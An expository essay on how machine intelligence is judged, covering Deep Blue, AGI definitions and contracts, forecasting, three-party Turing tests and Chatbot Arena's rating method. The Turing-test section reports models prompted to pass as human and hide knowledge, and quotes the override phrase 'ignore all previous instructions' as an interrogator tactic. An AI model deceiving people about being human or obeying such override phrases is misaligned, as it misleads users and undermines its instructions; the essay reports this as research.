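Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996, winning the opening game but losing the match 4–2. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice in that first game as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He had inferred a humanlike mind from the move, but Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that the program could only produce the next move. It had no concept of gambits or strategy and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?"

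The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported that others drew very different conclusions from the same games. Simon said Deep Blue was thinking, because it discarded useless lines as well as calculating. He conceded he had not expected brute force to play so large a part. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator and said human intelligence requires consciousness. Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He now placed chess below music and literature, which he thought required a soul.

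Hofstadter made this revision 15 months before Kasparov lost a match, and he attributed it to a decade of progress in computer chess. Davis agreed that events had disproved the prediction but still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. His reason was that Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that his point would remain even if a later program defeated this ability, but Kasparov's win is poor evidence for the point if a loss would not have counted against it.

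In May 1997, an improved Deep Blue won a six-game rematch. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter granted that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asked "so what?", because it reveals nothing about how people play. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who had once treated chess as a central problem, also complained that it had produced no new theories of how to imitate human intelligence. Both complaints are about what researchers learned, and they could be correct whether or not Deep Blue was intelligent.

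### Why solved problems stop counting

Three well-known descriptions of the AI effect differ on what changes when a machine succeeds. The historian Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, wrote of an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people tend to dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence in about 1970 as "whatever machines haven't done yet." He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

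Tesler complained in his *CV* that people usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. The misquotation changes his claim from one about what intelligence is to one about which work gets labeled "AI".

IBM's publicity for Deep Blue illustrates the dispute over the AI label. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, noted that IBM denied on its website that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Yet the program's core method, searching ahead and scoring the resulting positions, was among the oldest in AI. IBM did credit expert systems, an offshoot of AI with a better reputation, for the opening moves, though the program simply looked these up in a table. Korf suspected that IBM was avoiding the term "AI" because the field's broken promises had tainted it. If so, IBM's denial may not have reflected any view about whether Deep Blue thinks.

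Brooks's observation is more about how people judge intelligence. Knowing how a program works can be a good reason to think less of it. ELIZA's rules, for example, show that it forgets nearly everything the user says, so we can predict which conversations it will fail at. But being able to describe a mechanism is not in itself a reason to think less of it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) made this argument against commentators who said that Deep Blue only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the brain's billions of neurons presumably work that way too. Suppose a grandmaster recognises a position because it resembles one of 10,000 he has studied. We call this insight because the right position "just occurs" to him. If a computer checks the 10,000 positions one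 by one, we can see how it finds the match and no longer call it insight.

McDermott also compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Hofstadter's. He thought that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter used "thinking" to mean a particular process, which Deep Blue bypassed, while McDermott used it to mean what the process achieves, so no chess match could settle their disagreement.

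### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of criterion

On one reading of this history, people redefine intelligence so they can keep seeing humans as distinctive. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes this view to Hofstadter, who has argued that people downgrade tasks to mechanical abilities once machines can do them. On the other reading, Deep Blue showed that chess had always been a poor proxy for intelligence, and dropping it was ordinary scientific correction.

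The motive behind a revision does not settle whether it is right. Someone desperate to keep humans special could still be correct that chess skill does not require general intelligence. It is more useful to ask whether people said in advance that meeting the old criterion would be enough, whether the new criterion has a reason that does not depend on the machine's success, and whether we would hold humans to it.

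McDermott's own criterion, breadth, does well. He judged Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, though he allowed that it was "a little bit" intelligent. Hofstadter's prediction had already depended on breadth in 1979, so the criterion was not an afterthought in 1997. We can also apply it to people, who can nearly always discuss a game they have played. But the objection that Deep Blue only searched blindly fails the third question, because nobody examines a grandmaster's neurons before granting that the grandmaster is thinking.

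Hofstadter had come close to saying that chess would be enough, so he needed to admit he was wrong, and he did. The machine's success was a good reason to abandon his old criterion. He also had some independent reason to turn to music and literature, because he already valued them highly in 1979. But most people cannot compose or write at an artistic level, and we do not conclude that they lack intelligence. The same problem affects the proposal that Selmer Bringsjord, a researcher in logic and AI, made after the match in *Blues for Deep Blue*, published in The Wilson Quarterly. He argued that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations and that the true test is creativity, such as writing fiction.

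Searle did not change his criteria because of Deep Blue. He had already argued against mechanical thought and had never accepted chess as a test, and his reason for requiring consciousness was independent of the match. However, he named no performance that would show a machine had met this requirement, so it cannot help anyone decide whether this year's system is more capable than last year's.

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* offers another way to answer the second question, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and an observer found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding circles to their model of the heavens, but these additions only accounted for old observations and did not predict anything new. A revised criterion for intelligence resembles the Neptune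 case if its supporters build a new test and predict what it will reveal. The essay counts the successive versions of the ARC puzzles as revisions of this kind.

New tests can still mislead if their designers always choose tasks that current machines cannot do. Machines would then fail every new test at first, however much they had improved. A fair assessment also has to count the tests machines have already passed, even if those tests showed less than people had hoped.

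### Looser standards for general intelligence

The criterion can also become easier to meet. This can happen especially easily with artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people use the term so differently. The first two definitions below come from the history of the term in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

| Origin | What counts as AGI | Comparison with humans |
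|---|---|---|
| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | A system that rivals the brain in complexity and speed, and can be used almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed | Nearly the full range of human work |
| Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's book, 2007 | A system that solves varied complex problems, learns to solve new ones, and has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control | None |
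| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Better than humans at most such work |

Someone could argue that a language model already meets the second definition while admitting that it falls well short of the third. Switching from the third definition to the second would let them announce AGI without any new result. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who thinks the term was more useful in about 2006, when it distinguished distant general systems from programs that did one thing, such as filtering spam. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions but not others', so the term no longer identifies a single goal.

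Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article opens with a friend who believes that AI has already achieved humanlike intelligence, because most people in 1995 would have said so if they had seen today's systems. This argument reasonably holds the standard fixed. But people in 1995 would have been giving a first impression, as ELIZA's early users did, with no experience of how such systems fail, so their answer would be evidence only about how people attribute intelligence to machines.

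Béchard also mentions that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. As Lin stressed, a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a language model. The score may therefore not support the same conclusion about GPT-4 as it would about a human candidate, even if treating them alike seems fair. Chess had already misled people in this way, since Deep Blue could not explain checkmate, which any human champion can do.

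Béchard jokes that the new standard for AI came to include solving PhD-level mathematics, writing prizewinning fiction and making fortunes on the stock market. Hardly any human could do all of this. A declaration of AGI means little without a definition, because the right standard depends on it. Béchard's list is too strict if AGI means intelligence at the level of an ordinary person, but matching an ordinary person is too loose a standard if AGI means outperforming the best specialists in everything.

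### A contract that depended on AGI

The definition of AGI had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support its work towards AGI, and the partnership tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had achieved it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim.

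According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers, also lasted until AGI. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products, including "post-AGI" ones, until 2032.

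OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one, so it was sensible to take the final decision away from both. But Microsoft's announcement included no definition of AGI, no test and no explanation of who would choose the experts. Béchard asked how such a panel would decide. The charter's definition would not have helped much, because it leaves open whether "most" work means most tasks or most of their economic value, and whether the humans in the comparison are average workers or experts. The commission that watched Clever Hans in 1904 was also independent and expert, but it had no procedure for telling whether the horse was doing arithmetic or responding to unconscious signals.

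The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in which neither AGI nor the panel appears. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, called this phrase an apparent reference to the old AGI clause. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company's products and contracts, concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone. Because the payments now had a fixed end date, the companies no longer needed anyone to recognise AGI to settle them.

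### Setting the criteria beforehand

Burnell and colleagues published their framework a month before the contract changed. They propose measuring progress towards AGI by comparing systems with people on ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework covers only what a system accomplishes, not how, so the complaint about blind search doesn't apply.

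The procedure has three steps.

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. They should also vary in format, because an odd format can raise or lower scores by itself.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least a secondary-school education.
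3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten results make up its cognitive profile.

Keeping the ten results separate prevents a great strength from hiding a weakness. Deep Blue, for example, would have scored far above any human on one kind of problem but been unable to attempt most of the other tasks.

The framework does not specify which profile would count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Even the second system would need further scrutiny. They write that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". This standard is strange when applied to people, because half the sample falls below the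 median on memory alone, and others will fall below it on attention or reasoning. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still be below the median on at least one.

The framework also leaves some important choices open, including how to combine the tasks within a faculty into one score. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are sufficient. They recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use, but acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Until researchers settle these points, the framework is clearer about what kind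 of evidence they need than about what result would be enough.

Forecasters can at least record their own expectations in advance. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. She used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes about half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

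By 5 March, Cotra (2026) thought her earlier forecast for the end of the year was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 METR tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long.

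The new result of 12 hours did not refute the January forecast of 24, because the year had ten months left. Even at the old rate of growth, though, 12 hours in February would grow to between 30 and 40 hours by December, close to the top of her original range. Her new guess was much higher and required about three doublings in ten months. The starting point was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the test set contained few very long tasks and the model could already complete nearly all of the set.

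Because Cotra had written down a measure, a date and a range, readers could see how far her expectations had moved and in which direction. Hofstadter's prediction had no date, and Simon's "within a decade" was 30 years too early. But a precise forecast can still use a poor measure, and Cotra raised doubts about hers. A month-long software project usually breaks down into smaller tasks, so a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She discussed a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a whole team of people. This would change the criterion, but for a reason that applies equally to human work, and she did not propose changing her January forecast to make it look better.

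### Giving up human likeness as the measure

In August 2026, Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues proposed in *Science* that evaluators stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises their article. The researchers think the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, still shapes ideas about AGI and superintelligence, although researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago.

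One alternative is to assess AI systems from three standpoints. "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, without ranking all systems on a single scale up to human level and beyond. "Partnership" concerns whether working with the system supports people's thinking or makes them dependent and erodes their skills. "Systemicity" concerns the wider and longer-term effects on society.

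The first of these would avoid much of the trouble with chess. Someone choosing a practice opponent for a grandmaster doesn't need to know whether Deep Blue is intelligent, and someone hiring a chess commentator would reject a machine that can't explain checkmate. The first also drops the assumption behind DeepMind's framework that human abilities are a key reference point. Researchers could still compare people and machines on tasks that matter for a role, but they would not need to combine the results to judge whether the machine was humanlike.

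The other two standpoints concern how well a system works as a partner and how it affects society, not whether it can do more than its predecessor. A more capable system might be a worse partner because people stop practising what it does well for them. Its effects on society depend on who uses it and for what, so the same system could do good in one setting and harm in another.

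## The Turing test with ELIZA as a control

The only criterion in the Turing test is how humanlike a machine seems. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing reasoned that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. He suggested five minutes of questioning by an "average interrogator", but did not specify who the participants should be or how much they should know about each other.

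### Why a human witness makes the test stricter

In a simpler, two-party version, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In an earlier two-party study, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. These figures depend partly on how readily the judges call any partner human, and they mean little unless we also know how often the same judges call real people human.

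In Turing's three-party version, the judge has to decide which of two witnesses is human. A judge who thinks both seem human can only guess, and so will pick the machine 50% of the time on average. The judge also knows that exactly one witness is a machine, and can compare its replies with a real person's rather than an imagined one's. Judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time under these conditions.

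Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the first results in which a machine did as well as the people it competed against. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes to reach a verdict. The programs delayed each reply by a time that depended on the length of the messages. The 1,023 rounds lasted a median of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

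The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that builds replies from keyword rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each run with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

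| Chosen as the human | Undergraduates | Prolific users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### What ELIZA rules out

A program passed if interrogators did not pick out the human significantly more than half the time. But if interrogators had clicked at random to collect their payment, they would also have been right about half the time, and every program would have passed. ELIZA is the control for this. Interrogators identified the person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so most of them were paying attention, and five minutes of text was enough to reveal at least a large difference between a program and a person.

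ELIZA also shows how well a program can do when it has no understanding and relies on what people read into its words. Both models with the persona did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups, so the ELIZA effect alone does not explain their success.

ELIZA is a crude control, though, because interrogators who can spot it might still miss subtler differences. Having few games also makes it easy to find no significant difference. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt met the standard among Prolific users, who chose it in 32 of 76 games, but fell well short among undergraduates. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more than half the time. Random clicking or a small sample would be unlikely to produce that.

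ELIZA's score is a good reason not to read these percentages as a ranking of ability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5, given the basic prompt, did significantly better than ELIZA, even though both can answer questions on almost any subject and ELIZA can't answer any. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they expected an AI to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA seemed sarcastic or too rude.

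Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, in case five minutes had been too short to expose the models. In 396 games, 205 new Prolific users exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA's share dropped to 17%. Both models passed again, but the extra time may still have mattered. LLaMa had won 65% of its shorter games with Prolific users, and although the drop to 56% could easily be chance, it could also be a small effect of longer questioning. It is even harder to tell why GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, because both the model and the time limit had changed.

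### The same model with a different prompt

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the underlying model. In the labelling experiments, people heard different things about the same system, whereas here the judges' instructions stayed the same and the replies changed. The model could already write like a shy young person who uses slang, but it did not do so when told only to seem human.

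This makes it easy to mistake a better prompt for a better model. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 73%, 52 points higher than GPT-4o without it. But GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the basic prompt, so 37 of those points come from the persona and only 15 from the change of model. Nobody in this study gave GPT-4o the persona, so we don't know how it would have scored with it.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the claim that the models passed, because every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open who deserves the credit for knowing what would look human. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models and kept the prompt that worked best. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models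 can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires.

In a later experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that their human participants received, and asked it to write a prompt that would let a language model play the part credibly. They then used that prompt in a three-party test in Finnish, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They expected the model to fail, since it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But the model passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 took the machine for the human and three were undecided.

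This suggests that a newer model can work out for itself how to seem human, but 36 verdicts are too few to show that judges were at chance. Given the margin of error, judges like these could be right twice as often as they are wrong. The test also had no weak program like ELIZA to show whether the judges could catch a poor imitation.

The human witnesses in San Diego had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. GPT-4.5's 73% therefore means that its replies fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real person's replies did, not that it is more human than people are.

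### What judges asked and what gave the machine away

Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, although Turing imagined that they might ask about chess, arithmetic or poetry. They more often asked whether the witness was human (19%). In 61% of the games, they made small talk about topics such as the witness's day or job, and in half, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences.

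The interrogators' most common reasons for their verdicts, at 27%, concerned the witness's writing style, such as a typing error or a "human" turn of phrase. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Some interrogators could say only that one witness felt right.

Interrogators were most often right when they used less popular approaches, such as typing random letters or nonsense words, or trying a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions (such as "ignore all previous instructions"). Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models learn from a great deal of text about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe these things easily. The higher accuracy of interrogators who sent strange messages does not prove that the messages work, because the people who thought of sending them may have been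 better judges anyway. Undergraduates, for example, were more accurate than Prolific users with nearly every strategy.

Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged witnesses by how directly they handled questions, or by what they didn't know. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. A language model therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass, and a successor that knew more could do worse if it did not hide the extra knowledge.

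In the Finnish test, many judges looked for colloquial language, and it misled them. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 verdicts on single questions by the main reason for each. Among the 58 based on language, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 20. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, with 10 more right than wrong out of 73. They also seemed to do better when they tested for known limits of language models, with seven more right than wrong out of 24, though this result was not quite significant. The two researchers initially disagreed on how to classify 39% of the verdicts, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the result for language is large, and it means that the judges were not simply guessing, since many had a definite idea of how a person writes and the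 model matched it.

### Evidence in the text that judges miss

Zhao and colleagues tested a statistical classifier and GPT-5 on the same texts that people judged. Unlike a pass rate alone, their experiments can show whether the judges missed evidence that a machine wrote the text or there was no such evidence to find.

The researchers used written answers to questions about short stories rather than live chat, and each of 3,824 people made a single judgment. They kept only answers that showed a correct understanding of the story, so nobody could identify the machine by looking for bad reasoning.

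People's sensitivity (d′) was much lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4, but the classifier could still separate most of the answers. GPT-5 could too. Its d′ was about 2, close to the maximum of about 2.6 that the study's method allows, because each rate was based on only four judgments. People's difficulty with GPT-5 therefore came partly from their own limits as judges.

The study also found a likely cause. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and people correctly treated length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers no longer differed in length, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People still gave length considerable weight and made little use of the new signs. Frequent chatbot users were better at identifying the machine's answer and relied more on punctuation and errors. This fits the idea that people learn the signs of one generation of models and then need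 time to learn those of the next.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, since the classifier had learned from labelled examples, while people got one attempt with no feedback. GPT-5 was also judging text written by GPT-5, and may have recognised its own habits. It judged well but explained its judgments poorly. Its explanations gave detail as a sign of AI, for example, but its choices show that it treated detail as a sign of a person. People's stated reasons matched their choices better, which is some reason to take interrogators' explanations seriously.

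Nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person in these answers, so they don't show what happens when a model plays a persona in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tests this case by asking other programs to pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games. The interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, GPT-5.5 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for the statistical patterns of machine-written text, 89%.

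The persona misled the language models as well as the people. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% against programs without a persona to 59% against programs with one, and the interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's stayed about the same. The persona therefore changed the features that readers pay attention to, but left a statistical trace that a detector could still find. But GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games against ELIZA, whose text does not resemble a language model's, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

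Claude and GPT-5.5 came out after the models they were judging, so they may have been trained on similar output. It is unclear how well they would judge newer systems. Their advantage over people may also be limited to text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. Several of the models labeled almost everything human, a bias that the three-party test prevents.

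### The dispute over what passing shows

Turing's argument assumes that an interrogator who cannot tell the machine from the human has been looking at the things that matter for intelligence, but the San Diego interrogators mostly looked at other things. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of people and defies their expectations of machines. In 1950, chess and arithmetic might have distinguished people from machines. Computers are now so good at both that skill in them no longer suggests a human, and interrogators look for personality and humour instead.

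If people's expectations change, scores from different years are hard to compare. The same model could do worse over time because people had learned its habits. An unchanged control such as ELIZA would help reveal such changes, but a stable ELIZA score would not prove that people had learned nothing about newer models.

Sceptics can also say that the models passed by superficial tricks, such as slang and lower-case typing. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks might save a model from failing but cannot explain success, since in the three-party test a model has to seem more human than at least half of the humans it competes against. This does not quite follow, because a model could beat the human witnesses mainly on style if interrogators rely on style and the witnesses are not aiming for a particular one. The effect of the persona makes this more plausible. A second weak control would help,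 such as an ELIZA script rewritten in the persona's slang. If that program still did badly, style alone could not explain the models' success.

Segersven and Henttonen think critics who dismiss fluent conversation as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes. Sociologists have long used the same game to test whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. In earlier work, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. A language model trying to pass as a rock climber knew the slang and the facts, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On this view, a model that passes has shown that members of one social world find it credible as one of them, though it may still fail in another. This ability is real but much narrower than general intelligence.

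The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that there is a single Turing test. His *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and take the replies at face value, from incredulous ones, who know what they think intelligence requires and probe for it. He argues that language models have passed with credulous judges but not with incredulous ones. Calling a language model intelligent therefore shows more about us than about the model. Rapaport compares the verdict to that of a cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others love.

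Yet Rapaport also lists abilities that he thinks language models lack, such as forming and carrying out their own plans, revising beliefs and caring about truth. These are claims about the systems, and some of them can be tested without asking how anyone reacts. He acknowledges that the list may date quickly, and the claim about planning already looks doubtful. Within two months of his essay, Cotra described a model that completed software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, which seems hard to do without some kind of planning.

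He advises treating everything a language model writes with some suspicion, whether or not it has passed a test. Jones draws a similar lesson from the deception involved. As he told UC San Diego, the Turing test is "a game about lying for the models", and they seem to be very good at it. The experiments give the most direct evidence for this ability. With a suitable prompt, several models can make ordinary people believe for 5 or 15 minutes that they are talking to a human, even when those people know that one of their two partners is a machine.

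It is still unclear whether Rapaport's incredulous judges would identify the models. Familiarity with language models did not consistently make the San Diego interrogators more accurate, but few if any were specialists of the kind he has in mind. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. If trained judges then identified the same models with the same persona, it would show that the original passes depended on the judges' inexperience.

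## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by user votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing language models. Visitors choose between two candidates, as judges do in the three-party Turing test, but they pick the answer they prefer rather than the one they think is human. The project started in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a research group called LMSYS. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, by which time it had more than five million users a month.

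### From votes to ratings

A user types any prompt and gets answers from two randomly chosen models whose names are hidden until the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that users cast before seeing the names count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when the site had collected about 240,000 votes.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a single rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

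$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and $10^{-0.25}$ is 0.562, so A should win 1/1.562, or about 64%, of the votes, leaving ties aside. A lead of 400 points would give 91%. Chatbot Arena fits the ratings to all the votes together, so a model gets more credit for beating a strong rival than for beating a weak one.

Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions. A general drop in users' standards does not raise any model above the others, because even an easily impressed user has to choose between two answers. But users may also start to care about different things, such as a friendlier tone, which can change the ratings even if the models stay the same.

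Small leads mean very little. In September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on the rankings, put Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505. With a two-point lead, a model is expected to win 50.3% of the votes between the two, and the margins of error were four or five points. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each score, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' margins of error. In one of its late-2026 tables, the model in fifth place could have been anywhere from third to tenth.

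Models far apart in rank can still get similar shares of the vote. In the same table, which Arena calculated without adjusting for style, the top model was only 98 points ahead of the one in 100th place, so it would lose about 36% of the votes between them. Perhaps both models handle most everyday prompts well, or users often can't tell which answer is better. The first explanation is probably at least partly right, because the operators reported in 2025 that the hardest 5.5% of prompts separate the models more sharply.

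### Estimating the effect of style

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, was tied for sixth place with Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This did not match what many users said about the two models, and the site's operators suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with a lot of formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they tested this. They counted the length of each answer in tokens and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and added the differences to the regression that produces the ratings:

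$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma z$$

The left side is the log-odds of A winning. The β terms are the two models' strengths, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. With four style features, each has its own z and γ. The rating scale is log-odds rescaled so that 100 points equal 0.58.

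LMSYS calculated z by dividing the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The regression can separate the effect of length from the models' strengths because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter. If all sorts of models do better when their answer is the longer one, the regression attributes this to length.

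In an example with invented numbers, model A leads model B by 0.58 in log-odds, which means it wins 64% of the votes. A usually writes longer answers, and the regression attributes 0.30 of the lead to their length. That leaves 0.28, so if the two models wrote equally long answers, A would be expected to win about 57% of the votes ($1/(1 + e^{-0.28}) \approx 0.57$), a lead of 49 rating points instead of 100.

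In the real data, length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of their apparent appeal came from appearing in longer answers. Controlling for these style features moved several models a long way in the ranking.

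| Rank in August 2024 | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

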